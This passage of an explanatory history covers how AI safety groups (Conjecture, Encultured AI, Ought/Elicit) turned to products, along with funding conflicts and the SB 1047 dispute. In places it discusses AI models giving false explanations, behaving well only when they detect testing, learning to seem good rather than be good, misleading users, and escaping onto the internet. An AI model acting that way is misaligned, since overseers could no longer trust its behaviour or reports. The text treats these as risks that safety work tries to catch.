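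Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, replied that selling products could be "the beginning of the end". He argued that if Conjecture showed how profitable AI could be, other people would copy it. He added that it might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, during which alignment would get less attention. He suggested a modest product in a small market that Conjecture could dominate, with branding that didn't suggest AI. But he admitted he wasn't sure what he would do himself if rich donors refused to pay, and he thought the team was more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected.

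### Verbalize and "cognitive emulation"

In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a subscription service that turned recorded speech into text. The product was harmless, in that better transcription brings nobody much closer to dangerous AI, but it was hard to make money from. OpenAI had already released Whisper, a good transcription model, for free, and companies such as Otter and Fireflies were selling similar services. Critics found Verbalize easy to use but thought it no more powerful than the free software, though they hadn't measured it. Pace had recommended a small market that Conjecture could have to itself, but the transcription market was crowded.

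Conjecture was also shifting its research to cognitive emulation, which means building AI systems that reason in steps like a person's and are limited in what they can do. If a firm asks a large language model whether a contract breaks the firm's rules, nobody can be sure how the model reached its answer, and the explanation it gives may not be the real one. A system built on Conjecture's principles would divide the job into stages, such as finding the relevant clauses, comparing each with a rule and recording the result, so that a person could check every stage and see where a mistake occurred.

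The safety argument was that such a system would do only the kinds of thinking its designers had put into it. It would be less likely to reach good answers through alien reasoning that fails in new situations, and it couldn't easily pursue a plan of its own, because no single part would do enough to have one. The commercial argument was nearly the same, since businesses also want software whose mistakes they can trace. Conjecture promised customers in its marketing that they could assemble AI from components and automate real workflows. If the idea worked, Conjecture would be selling safety itself, whereas Verbalize could at best have funded separate safety research at the company.

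But if each stage is a call to a large neural network, Conjecture has replaced one large opaque computation with many smaller ones, which may help but doesn't remove the problem. A system confined to human-like steps might also be slower or weaker than an ordinary model, and customers would then have to value the extra safety enough to accept worse performance. Conjecture may have had answers to these objections, but it withheld many of the technical details under a policy meant to stop potentially dangerous ideas from spreading, and by June 2023 it had not responded to commenters who asked for a concrete research path.

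Many of the people behind Conjecture's best-known research had left by then. The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022. After the company turned to cognitive emulation, many of its interpretability researchers also left, including Lee Sharkey. He had led its work on sparse autoencoders, which are used to separate the mixed signals inside a neural network into features that people can interpret.

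The timing of Conjecture's decision to drop interpretability research fits disappointment with the results at least as well as a lack of commercial demand. The founders had just called the results disappointing. In the same review, they announced that limited funding was forcing them to concentrate on a single agenda, which at that point still included interpretability. Limited funding probably left them fewer options, and their disappointment probably influenced which one they chose.

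### The Omega critique

In June 2023 two people posting anonymously as Omega published a long critique of Conjecture. It was the second in a series on safety organisations with large budgets, after a piece on Redwood Research. The pair described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the EA community. They urged most people to work elsewhere and funders to withhold funding until Conjecture had changed its governance.

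The critics thought all of Conjecture's public research combined would not match one paper at an academic workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference. They considered this poor for a team of about twenty with $10 million, and partly blamed leaders who had little research experience and had hired too fast. They preferred the output of Redwood, which had drawn on similar people and received similar funding.

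According to Omega, Conjecture tried to raise a Series B, a second large investment round, from EA-aligned investors so that it could be mainly an alignment research organisation. The round largely failed, so the company turned further towards ordinary venture capital. Omega believed that many of the existing investors had little interest in alignment. If so, Conjecture would have to show a path to profit before it could raise much more.

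From there the critics reasoned about what the search for profit would do:

1. Conjecture finds a promising product and builds it on its own language models.
2. A competitor copies the product using a stronger model rented from a company such as OpenAI, and does it better.
3. Conjecture must then either train a model as strong as the competitor's or rent one itself.
4. Training one would put Conjecture into the race it had promised to stay out of, while renting one would send its customers' money to the companies it criticised.

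They thought it likely that Conjecture would get stuck on its products and choose to train larger models. Leahy's record added to their worry. They argued that at EleutherAI he had also expanded before getting alignment results and had relied on sponsors who wanted powerful models more than safe ones. One sponsor, the computing company CoreWeave, had used EleutherAI's models to sell a commercial service.

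Omega also questioned the company's oversight. It understood that the founders held most of the votes, that venture investors owned about a third of the company, and that no outside board or trust could overrule anyone. The secrecy policy made this worse because it kept projects separate and gave only Leahy access to all of them, so an employee who might have objected to a dangerous project might never have heard of it. Omega suggested a clause that would transfer the shares' voting rights, but not their financial value, to independent advisers once the company passed a certain size or very powerful AI seemed close.

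Founder control was also less secure than it sounded. If investors already held a third of the shares, another round in which they bought a quarter of the enlarged company would have cut everyone else's stake from two thirds to half, leaving the founders with less than half if employees owned any shares. Leahy could have kept his pledge only by raising little more money, which would have ended his plan to grow quickly, or by using special voting shares.

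Most seriously, Omega questioned Conjecture's honesty, reporting that it had pitched investors a much more product-focused company than the one it described to effective altruists. An unnamed but experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, although its main concern was safety. Omega had also heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing in the field when talking to government officials. Readers had to take these claims on trust because the two people behind Omega and their sources were all anonymous.

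| Omega's claim | Basis offered in 2023 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The research was weak | Published work and the critics' judgement | Leahy and colleagues had been almost as harsh, though some readers valued the simulator work highly |
| A round aimed at EA-aligned investors largely failed | None stated | The founders described slow, disappointing fundraising, but no Series B |
| Investors and safety researchers heard different plans | Confidential sources | Current and former staff, also unnamed, disagreed |
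| Conjecture overstated its standing to officials | Confidential sources | None in public |
| Weak products would lead to training or renting stronger models | Reasoning from the company's public plans | No public sign that Conjecture trained a leading model |
| Founders held most votes with no outside check | The critics' "understanding" | Conjecture announced that its founders had complete control |

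The accusation about officials rested partly on a disagreement over who counts as an expert. When a commenter asked Omega to explain it, Omega answered that Conjecture's leaders weren't at the level of researchers at places like Redwood, mainly because their research was worse. Another commenter, an academic safety researcher, objected that someone advising a government needs to understand the problem and the range of opinion about it, and that Leahy did reasonably well by that standard. It would have been worse to present a disputed view as the field's consensus, but Omega gave no example of Conjecture doing that.

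Omega also wanted Conjecture to match the governance of OpenAI, whose non-profit parent then controlled its business. One reader called this absurd, since OpenAI seemed far more dangerous. Omega's argument about legal structure was reasonable, because outside control has value even when the company under it behaves badly. But eighteen months later OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control, so the structure was less secure than it had seemed.

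### Conjecture's reply, and the critics' own interests

Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. It agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. Its main complaint was about the sourcing. It said most of the content drew on its confidential discussions with FTX's regrantors in August 2022, so either someone had leaked them or one of the authors had taken part, and it objected that the authors had disclosed none of this.

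Conjecture also accused Omega of treating a disagreement about strategy as a matter of character. Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it wanted a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Omega recommended the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as better places to work. Leahy had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Conjecture noted that none of those companies' leaders had.

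This was a fair criticism of Omega's priorities, but the reply did not address the reported failure of the funding round, the lack of an outside check on the founders, or what Conjecture had told its investors. The company offered to debate anyone in public and to publish the discussions with the regrantors if the other participants agreed. Omega welcomed publication but said they had no time for a debate.

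Omega denied that the critique relied on the private discussions, saying that more than 90% of it came from public information and their own impressions. They removed an account of one conversation and some figures for Conjecture's growth plans, which they thought Conjecture might have been referring to. They also softened their tone and, within days, went from advising people not to work at Conjecture to advising them to generally prefer most other safety organisations. They didn't say whether either of them had been a regrantor.

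The critics had explained at the start of the series that signing their names would be professionally unwise, and had warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. The warning was honest, but it left readers to guess what the bias might be. Either author could have worked for one of the organisations they recommended, competed with Conjecture for grants or staff, or helped to turn down its funding requests. They could have admitted or ruled out each of these conflicts in a sentence or two without revealing who they were.

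Critics still had good reasons to stay anonymous. In a field this small, a critic may later need a job, a reference or a grant from someone the organisation knows, so requiring critics to sign their names would mostly have silenced those with the least power. Conjecture was also the fiscal sponsor of the London programmes of MATS and ARENA, which train new alignment researchers, and handled their money and administration. Omega pointed out that people hoping to join those programmes might hesitate to criticise Conjecture.

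Omega's anonymity matters little when readers can check a claim themselves. In 2019, as a student, Leahy announced that he had replicated OpenAI's GPT-2. Omega compared the published scores on a standard test of predicting text, where lower is better. Leahy's model scored 43.79, the full GPT-2 scored 18.34, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 scored 29.41. Omega acknowledged that Leahy had publicly admitted his mistakes and that getting so far alone took skill. Anyone can look up these numbers and decide how much a student's error should count against a chief executive four years later. The claim about investors mattered more, but nobody outside the original conversations could check it.

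### Did the investors care about safety?

One commenter, who claimed no stake in Conjecture but had asked people who worked there, questioned how Omega knew that the company's investors weren't worried about AI. As the commenter understood it, Conjecture had managed to choose backers who took catastrophic risk seriously, and Leahy had been very direct with them about his motives. The commenter also distinguished venture funds, which must earn a return for their clients, from individuals investing their own money, who can back a cause they like.

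Another commenter thought it reasonable to assume that investors want profit unless shown otherwise. Omega added that their sources had spoken either to the investors or to Conjecture leaders who had taken part in the negotiations. Omega also cited Friedman, who had publicly expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly favoured releasing models openly, a position hard to reconcile with Conjecture's secrecy. They clarified that they were accusing Leahy only of giving investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding his interest in alignment.

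This clarification makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Conjecture's launch statement put alignment first and products second, and any investor could read it, so it is hard to believe that the company completely deceived its investors. But a founder can spend most of a meeting on whatever the listener cares about, and different investors may have formed different ideas of the company. Conjecture could have resolved much of the disagreement by publishing the slides it showed them. The commenter's sources had a stake in the company's reputation, and Omega's sources might have had grudges, so neither group is automatically credible.

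The investors' sincerity may also have mattered less than both sides supposed. A backer who fears AI catastrophe can't sustain a company without revenue indefinitely unless he keeps paying for it himself, which in effect makes him a donor. An investor who cares only about profit can't force a founder with most of the votes to train a bigger model, but he can refuse to fund anything else. Because Conjecture needed more money, its investors had influence beyond what their shares gave them.

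### What happened to the predictions

Leahy became better known for campaigning than for selling software. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023, spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, and worked with the campaign group ControlAI to press governments to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2024 he, Alfour and three others published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that the race to build AGI is dangerous.

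Conjecture kept trying to find a product. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software, which developed the idea of cognitive emulation into a general way of building programs with AI. Fifteen months later, in a retrospective on his blog, Leahy announced that the project was ending and that he would become ControlAI's US director. He had already been an adviser to the group, which says in *Superintelligent AI* that it wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.

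Omega had predicted that Conjecture would struggle with its products, and this seems mostly right. Verbalize did not become the profitable business that was supposed to pay for many alignment teams, and by 2024 the company was describing a different product. The closure suggests that Conjecture was earning less than Leahy had hoped for in 2022, since the founders would otherwise have had less reason to give it up. It doesn't prove that nobody would buy the products, because companies close for many reasons, including founders wanting to do something else.

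The critics also expected that trouble with products would push Conjecture into training larger models, but there is no public sign that it did. Conjecture's secrecy makes this harder to establish than it would be for most companies. But training a leading model already cost many times what Conjecture had raised, and no such model appeared, nor did the investment to pay for one. The lab shut, and its chief executive went to work full time on getting AI developers banned from building superintelligence. Omega had feared that commercial pressure would gradually turn the safety lab into another such developer.

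Omega may still have been right to worry about the incentive. Their prediction concerned a company under pressure to keep up with competitors, and Conjecture may never have had a product successful enough to be worth defending. Leahy might have refused to train a larger model even if offered $500 million, but there is no public record of such an offer.

### Safety, the market or a shortage of grants?

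Conjecture began as a business because its founders wanted to grow faster than donors would pay for. It had no grants to lose, and it was raising money in one of the best years AI safety funding had ever seen. A shortage of donor money explains more of what happened after the summer of 2022, when safety-minded funders gave less than Conjecture asked for and the founders decided to put more effort into products and venture capital. The funders gave less partly because they judged the research unfavourably, and the founders largely agreed with them.

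Verbalize fits the founders' stated plan of earning money from something harmless, but it is not evidence of their motives, because a firm with no interest in safety would also have had reason to build it, and several had built something similar. Cognitive emulation is better evidence that they meant what they said. A start-up that wanted only revenue in early 2023 could have rented the strongest model available and built a pleasant interface for it, as hundreds did. Conjecture chose a technically harder approach because it thought ordinary language models were dangerous, and it was still pursuing that approach at the end of 2024.

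It is difficult to say how much the business reduced Conjecture's safety research. The founders had promised that product work would not take resources from alignment. By Omega's estimate, about a third of the team was working on products in June 2023, or roughly seven people out of 22. The promise held if those seven were additional hires paid for by investors who would never have funded research, but not if Conjecture would otherwise have hired researchers. Much of the published interpretability work stopped when its authors left, and because of Conjecture's secrecy, outsiders cannot tell what replaced it. The large expansion of alignment research that product income was supposed to fund did not take place.

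The founders had deliberately arranged the company so that only they could refuse profitable but harmful work. They seem to have used this freedom roughly as they had said they would. While running a company backed by prominent AI investors, Leahy called for a halt to the industry's most ambitious projects, which can't have made fundraising easier. No outside board required this or could have stopped him from changing his mind.

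## Encultured AI and Ought: from alignment research to applications, 2022 to 2026

Encultured AI and Ought wanted their products to be part of their research, whereas Conjecture sold transcription software to fund unrelated research. Encultured planned a video game in which players would find out which AI systems behaved badly around people. Ought, a charity, built Elicit, a literature-search tool that Ought's founders hoped would show that AI could reason in steps a person can check. Encultured later switched from games to health care, and Elicit became a company in 2023.

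### A game for testing AI

Andrew Critch and Nick Hay announced the game in August 2022. Critch is a mathematician who helped found CFAR, worked at MIRI and then spent four years researching AI safety full time at the University of California, Berkeley. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* describes the company as a for-profit public benefit corporation.

In its launch post, Encultured AI proposed a game world that many people would enjoy in many different ways. Researchers would then introduce an experimental AI, which might wreck things players had built or slowly change how they treated each other. The founders reasoned that if the AI ruined the fun, nobody should let it act on its own in the real world. They hoped a popular enough game would let them challenge the leading AI labs to build a system whose play people would approve of.

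The founders thought market incentives would help their research, since a game that more people enjoyed would also be a richer place to test AI. They promised to keep the game open to experiments however the product developed. But such a test is informative only if the AI might spoil the game, which is something paying players don't want. A company with a million subscribers would therefore have a strong reason to admit only the AI systems it already trusted.

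A commenter on the announcement argued that once an AI works out that it is in a game and that people are testing it, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Members of the public would make no effort to hide the test from it. The commenter also thought it was unsafe to let a capable AI talk freely to large numbers of gullible strangers. Using a few experts under tight controls would be safer but would produce much less data. Another reader liked the project but wanted the public game limited to well-vetted models, with new ones tested only under high security.

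The test is better at identifying unsafe systems than at confirming that a system is safe. If an AI torments players, that is a good reason not to release it, but an AI that behaves well may be safe or may just be detecting that it is being watched. A test that only catches unsafe systems would still be useful, but it wouldn't give labs a standard their systems could pass, which was the founders' long-term hope.

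Other readers doubted that the game would ever exist. One, who had worked on several failed amateur game projects, thought there was about an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. He complained that they had written a lot about the AI and nothing about what players would do. When someone pointed out that the team included a game developer, the critic admitted he had missed this, but he still couldn't tell what the game was about. The launch post did contain commitments to avoid conscious suffering among the game's characters and to stop self-improving AI from escaping onto the internet. The critic suggested that Encultured build AI for existing studios in return for permission to run experiments in their games. That would have been far cheaper, and Encultured could have kept its research aim without producing a hit.

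### From players to patients

By 2024 the company had moved to health care. A reader returned to the launch post to ask what had gone wrong and whether another team could take over the designs. The four posts listed under the company's name on LessWrong are all from the launch, and none reports an experiment. The founders may have built prototypes and learned a good deal from them, but they left little that other researchers could use.

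Critch and Hay had considered health care in 2022 and nearly chose it. It appealed to them because products such as prosthetics would have made them deal directly with people's wellbeing, and because they thought powerful countries don't much fear each other's progress in medicine. They preferred a game mainly because privacy laws make medical data hard to get. The company later described health care as a likely next step after gaming. That is consistent with what the founders wrote in 2022, but it doesn't explain why they moved to health care before the game had produced any published results.

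In October 2024, Critch gave a reason with much higher stakes in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). He put the chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029 at 80%, and humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He estimated a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance that they would die out more slowly, as companies automated one industry after another until the economy no longer depended on people or met their needs.

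This second danger could arise even if AI fully obeyed its owners, because they might not care whether the rest of humanity survives. Critch had met a surprising number of AI developers who seemed comfortable with that. If he is right, alignment research can't solve the problem alone. He therefore wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming and education, because businesses with human customers have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and will lobby for it.

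Readers asked Critch how such industries would keep their political influence once machines had most of the economic and military power. He answered that humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, almost by definition, and that patients still have some influence over health care because they are its final customers. He explained why this influence would be valuable, but not how people would keep it. Another reader argued that industries run by machines for machines can grow so fast that anything made for humans soon becomes too small to matter. It is also hard to see how much one start-up could add, since health care is already one of the largest industries in the United States and has many lobbyists.

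Encultured does business as HealthcareAgents, which patients can hire to collect their medical records in one place, research a health question and prepare questions for a doctor's appointment. The staff build and use AI tools for this work but do not train AI on sensitive patient data. Critch compared the company to PicnicHealth, which matches patients with clinical trials, and said that Encultured offered more general research and advocacy. Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* also offers support to clinicians and lists the brand names that the company was trying out in advertisements, including BayesMed and CureWith.

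Any firm that wanted to help patients with AI might have built this, and would test brand names the same way. Critch also said he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity later destroyed itself. That motive would be enough to explain the company without any theory about extinction. He still spent a day to a day and a half each week on the problem of controlling AI, but did so through his Berkeley post and philanthropic work rather than the company.

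### Critch, Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

That philanthropic work connects Critch with Tallinn, one of the largest donors in AI safety. Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn funded. In 2019 the charity gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. The fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* credits Critch, Tallinn and three colleagues with developing its method for choosing grants. Critch remained a volunteer adviser to the fund. Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, a saved copy of his website, lists him as founder and part-time director of Survival and Flourishing Corporation, the company that now runs the process.

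In each round, a panel of recommenders reads the applications and estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. A computer program then gives the recommenders turns at assigning small sums to whatever they value most, until the money runs out. A project can therefore get a large grant because one recommender values it highly, even if the others are indifferent. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much weight each recommender gets, and they have the final say.

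In the first half of 2021 Tallinn gave $898,000 through this process to Critch's research at Berkeley, the fifth-largest grant of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names four of the six recommenders, and Critch isn't one of them. The other two chose to stay anonymous. Recommenders and funders were free to talk outside the meetings. The grant may well have been deserved, and it went to the university's foundation, not to Critch. But he had helped to design the process and was close to the donor, and the announcement doesn't describe any steps the fund took to keep him out of the decision.

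The fund did have a recusal rule in the second round of 2021. Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest, and the panel voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't otherwise join the discussion or assign money to it. This rule stops recommenders from paying themselves but does less to prevent favouritism among friends, because one enthusiastic colleague on the panel can still supply the whole grant.

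The Survival and Flourishing Fund often picks recommenders who run organisations that are applying to it. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, as recommenders for the main track. MIRI received a pledge to match up to $1,607,000 in donations from others.

| Round | Recommender | Organisation the recommender led | Awarded in that round |
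|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | Oliver Habryka | LessWrong | $1,055,000 |
| 2021, first half | Katja Grace | AI Impacts | $303,000 |
| 2021, second half | Oliver Habryka | Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 |
| 2025 | Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares | MIRI | up to $1,607,000 in matching funds |

These awards could have been made with everyone following the rule. The people who know AI safety groups best mostly work in them, so a panel without conflicts might know rather little. But recommenders who stay in the field will be judging one another's applications for years. When one of them is recused from a decision, the others still have a reason to be generous to a colleague who may be on the next panel.

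Encultured and HealthcareAgents don't appear in the fund's list of grants, which includes awards that its Initiative Committee makes without taking applications. According to Longterm Wiki, the committee consists of Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. Their absence from the list is some evidence that Critch didn't use his position to get grants for his company. The list leaves out private investments, which Tallinn also makes, so it doesn't show who funded the company. In his 2024 essay, Critch called Tallinn "my cofounder" without naming the venture, and he could have meant the fund.

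A company like Encultured can now apply for a grant in the ordinary way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, updated in March 2026, allow for-profit firms in four countries to receive grants without giving up shares. Survival and Flourishing Corporation pays these grants, and Tallinn is its main client. The rules contain nothing about recusal, and the fund doesn't generally track what grantees do afterwards. Since Critch is a director of the company that pays the grants and heads a company that could receive one, the fund should publish a rule for his case, even if it has never needed one.

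### Ought and the small steps

Ought had a more developed theory of how its product would help with safety. Like Conjecture with cognitive emulation, it wanted AI to work in stages that a person could check. If a doctor asked whether a drug prevents migraines, the system would first find the trials, then work out for each one what the control group took, how many patients dropped out and how large the effect was, and finally combine the answers.

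Checkable steps matter for safety because people may soon be unable to judge the work of very capable AI by looking at the result. If developers reward an AI for answers that seem good, it may learn to produce answers that only seem good. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, and his colleague Jungwon Byun argued in 2022 that developers should supervise the AI's reasoning instead. A person who can't judge whether an economic plan is wise might still be able to check each of the many small inferences behind it.

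The idea depends on whether hard questions can be divided this way. Ought first tried it with people, who each worked for a few minutes on part of a problem without seeing the rest. This badly hampers some kinds of thinking, since an expert often notices that something is wrong only because she has the whole problem in her head. Each step of a misleading argument can also look fine on its own. And if an AI chooses how to divide the question, someone has to check that choice as well.

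In January 2023, Ought's researchers published their most concrete results with language models. They found the step where a program went wrong, split that step into smaller ones and tested the program again. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% on whether patients had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about computer science papers.

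These large gains came from the kind of work that Elicit's users wanted done, which is good evidence that one project could serve both purposes for a time. But the experiment measured the accuracy of models that made mistakes because they were weak, while the safety argument is about models that might try to mislead people. An honest error in a summary of a drug trial is much easier to catch than a lie by a model cleverer than the reader.

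### Elicit becomes a company

Elicit spun out of Ought as a public benefit corporation in September 2023 and raised a $9 million seed round led by the venture firm Fifty Years. In February 2025 it announced a further $22 million round led by Spark Capital and Footwork. Spark had also led a large investment in Anthropic.

Ought's grants had never come close to the size of the seed round, at least from Tallinn's circle. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists three gifts to Ought: $100,000 in 2019, $542,000 in 2021 and $358,000 in the first half of 2023. They total $1 million, a ninth of what investors put into the seed round alone. The last gift was a third smaller than the second, and it came after FTX had collapsed and other donors had become more selective. Still, Ought was getting grants in the year of the spin-out, so it hadn't run out of donors. A search tool for researchers everywhere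 needs engineers, computing power and a sales team, and donors who care about AI catastrophe have little reason to pay for most of that.

The last gift also makes the terms on which Ought transferred Elicit important. Donors had given money for the charity's general support, and the charity had to receive fair value for its software in cash, shares or something else. If Ought took shares, its donors' money could still produce a return for charitable work. A low price would have moved some of the value of their gifts to the company's shareholders. The fund's list records the gifts but not the terms of the transfer. The same question arises with Apollo Research, a safety group that bought its own charity's assets.

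### Would anyone else have built it?

A company indifferent to AI safety would probably have built something close to Elicit. Consensus, a rival search engine for research papers, sells to many of the same people. By early 2025 Google and OpenAI both offered assistants that search the web for several minutes and write a report with citations. Scientists want to see where a claim comes from whether or not they have thought about AI risk, so any company that sells to them has to show its sources.

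Stuhlmüller and Byun could fairly reply that this was their aim. If customers will pay for reasoning they can check, the market will spread a safer way of building AI without anyone having to be persuaded of the danger. But customers want checking only as long as it helps them get right answers. Ought's gains came when models were bad at reading a whole paper at once. As models improve, a company may find that one opaque step is cheaper than twenty visible ones and just as accurate. Someone worried about deception would keep the twenty steps anyway. If a company kept them despite losing significant sales, that would be much better evidence of its concern for safety than citations, which its rivals also provide.

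Encultured's plan to let dangerous AI systems into its game, where they would annoy players, is decent evidence that Critch and Hay meant what they wrote about safety, because a studio that only wanted money had no reason to do this. HealthcareAgents is not good evidence of their sincerity, because its safety benefit depends on a theory about the politics of whole industries, which one firm's results can hardly confirm or refute.

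Critch seems to have turned to business with Encultured because he changed his mind about what works. He has written that it took him until 2021 to see that he should be building businesses that grow by helping people. He also thought such businesses could pay for themselves and so give good work another source of money. He wasn't short of grants. He received his Berkeley grant in 2021, the year he says he started working at the company, and in the second half of that year the fund had trouble finding enough good projects to support. The market mattered more for Ought, because Elicit had found users whose needs were larger than any safety grant could cover.

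Both groups published more about safety before they changed direction than after. Encultured had published plans but no results, so when it moved to health care, the field lost an experiment that might have failed anyway. Ought's best-known safety work all predates the spin-out. Elicit has kept improving its accuracy, but testing the original idea would require using the step-by-step method on a model that is trying to fool its users, and a literature-search company has no commercial need to do that.

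The legal form of both companies allows their boards to turn down profitable but harmful work, but doesn't require them to. They also face less temptation than Conjecture did, because they don't need to train a leading AI model to produce a patient's list of questions for the doctor or a table of clinical trials. Both can rent one, though this adds to the revenue of the AI developers they rent from. Critch has defended this, arguing that the more good people get from present AI models, the less tempting it will be to take risks with superintelligence.

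## Disputes over competing interests, 2024 and 2025

Readers of Encultured's launch post mostly doubted that its plan would work. Between July 2024 and April 2025, other people working on or around AI safety faced accusations about whose interests they served. Critics accused Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), of promoting a law that could bring customers to a company he partly owned. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress, apologised for not telling mathematicians that OpenAI was paying for their work. Three of Epoch's staff then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and critics complained that safety donors had funded the work that gave the founders their knowledge and standing.

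These disputes involve three different alleged wrongs, though people tend to call them all conflicts of interest. The first is promoting a rule that one stands to gain from. Disclosure doesn't settle this, because the person may already have disclosed the stake, and the obvious remedy is to give it up. The second is hiding a funder from people who rely on you, which wrongs them even if the money changed nothing, because they lost the chance to refuse. The third is using donated resources for another purpose, which wrongs the donors even when done publicly and is very hard to remedy because people can't give back what they have learned.

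### Gray Swan and SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required the developers of very large AI models to guard against catastrophe. Its three sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation that CAIS set up for policy work that American charities can't freely do themselves. Hendrycks was one of the bill's chief backers, according to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024). He also advised Elon Musk's xAI, which the bill might have regulated. He told Time that, to avoid conflicts of interest, he owned no xAI shares and took a salary of $1 a year.

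The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The most advanced models of the time took roughly a tenth as many calculations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), so at first only a few rich companies would have had to comply. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan that included a procedure to test for extreme dangers, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

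The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final text, also required these developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would see unredacted documents, assess the company's compliance and internal controls, and list any failures. The developer would publish the signed report, with sensitive parts removed, and send a copy to the state's attorney general. Auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly risked civil penalties of up to $10 million for related violations.

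Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July 2024. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company that had been working in secret, launched publicly with tools for securing AI models and finding their weaknesses. Its website listed Hendrycks as co-founder and chief strategy adviser. Nobody listening to his testimony without inside knowledge would have known that he owned part of the company.

On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024), an online technology publication, accused him of a possible conflict of interest. It argued that his lobbying arm had in effect written the bill, that Gray Swan could profit from demand for compliance tools, and that its founders might set the standards everyone used to judge whether a model was safe. In a podcast that May, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, had described a smaller role for the fund, saying that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his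 staff made the final decisions.

Pirate Wires later issued corrections saying that the bill would not have let the proposed state regulator pick the auditors, and that Wiener had approached CAIS about AI regulation before the Action Fund existed, then approached the fund about sponsoring the bill. The corrections weakened the suggestion that Hendrycks had designed the whole arrangement, but he still had a stake in the company.

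Hendrycks answered that the bill's audits resembled those of an accounting firm such as PwC, and would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he wasn't involved in any effort to do so. Pirate Wires replied that an auditor would need test data, and that Shade, one of Gray Swan's first products, could supply it.

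The bill's final text mostly supports Hendrycks on the audits. It required auditors to assess compliance, and developers to write plans specific enough for an outsider to see whether they had followed them. But developers also had to test with reasonable care, so an auditor could hardly have avoided forming some view of the tests. Pirate Wires had the better argument about the market, because developers would have had to test their models whether or not anyone audited them. They could have done the testing themselves, but a company that might have to prove in court that it had taken care would have had good reason to buy a respected outside tool. Gray Swan could therefore have gained from the bill without auditing anyone.

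The idea that Hendrycks's side wrote the audit rule to create business is less convincing. Under the early June version of the bill, the state would only have had to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The Assembly committee made audits compulsory from 2028, and later amendments moved the date to 2026. The Action Fund may have welcomed or even requested these changes, but the committee presented compulsory auditing as its own amendment. Gray Swan also had at least one contract that didn't depend on California, worth about £129,000, from the British government.

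On 25 July, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on SB 1047, promised not to become a compliance auditor and denied that its business depended on the bill. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in shares after "trolls" tried to discredit him, though any price for shares in such a young company is partly a guess.

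Giving up his Gray Swan shares was a good remedy for the alleged wrong, because Hendrycks could no longer profit from them if the bill passed. He did so a month before the legislature's final votes, so lawmakers could take it into account. But he acted only after critics had found the conflict, and he kept a working relationship with the company, whose other founders still stood to gain. The bill would have barred members of its proposed board from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, but the people who helped draft the bill faced no similar rule.

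Hendrycks's decision to give up his shares and keep lobbying is also fairly strong evidence that he did not back SB 1047 mainly to enrich himself, since someone with that motive would have kept the shares and toned down the lobbying. He may partly have been protecting his reputation, which was also valuable, but very few people in these disputes gave up anything they could have sold.

Opponents of the bill also had competing interests. According to Fortune (2024), the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, opposed it, arguing that it would stifle innovation, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from a later California bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. So neither bill created the compulsory audit market that worried Hendrycks's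 critics.

### What Epoch told the mathematicians

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a set of test questions for comparing AI models) made up of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The problems had to stay unpublished because a model trained on the answers could score well without being good at mathematics. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The same day, Epoch publicly thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

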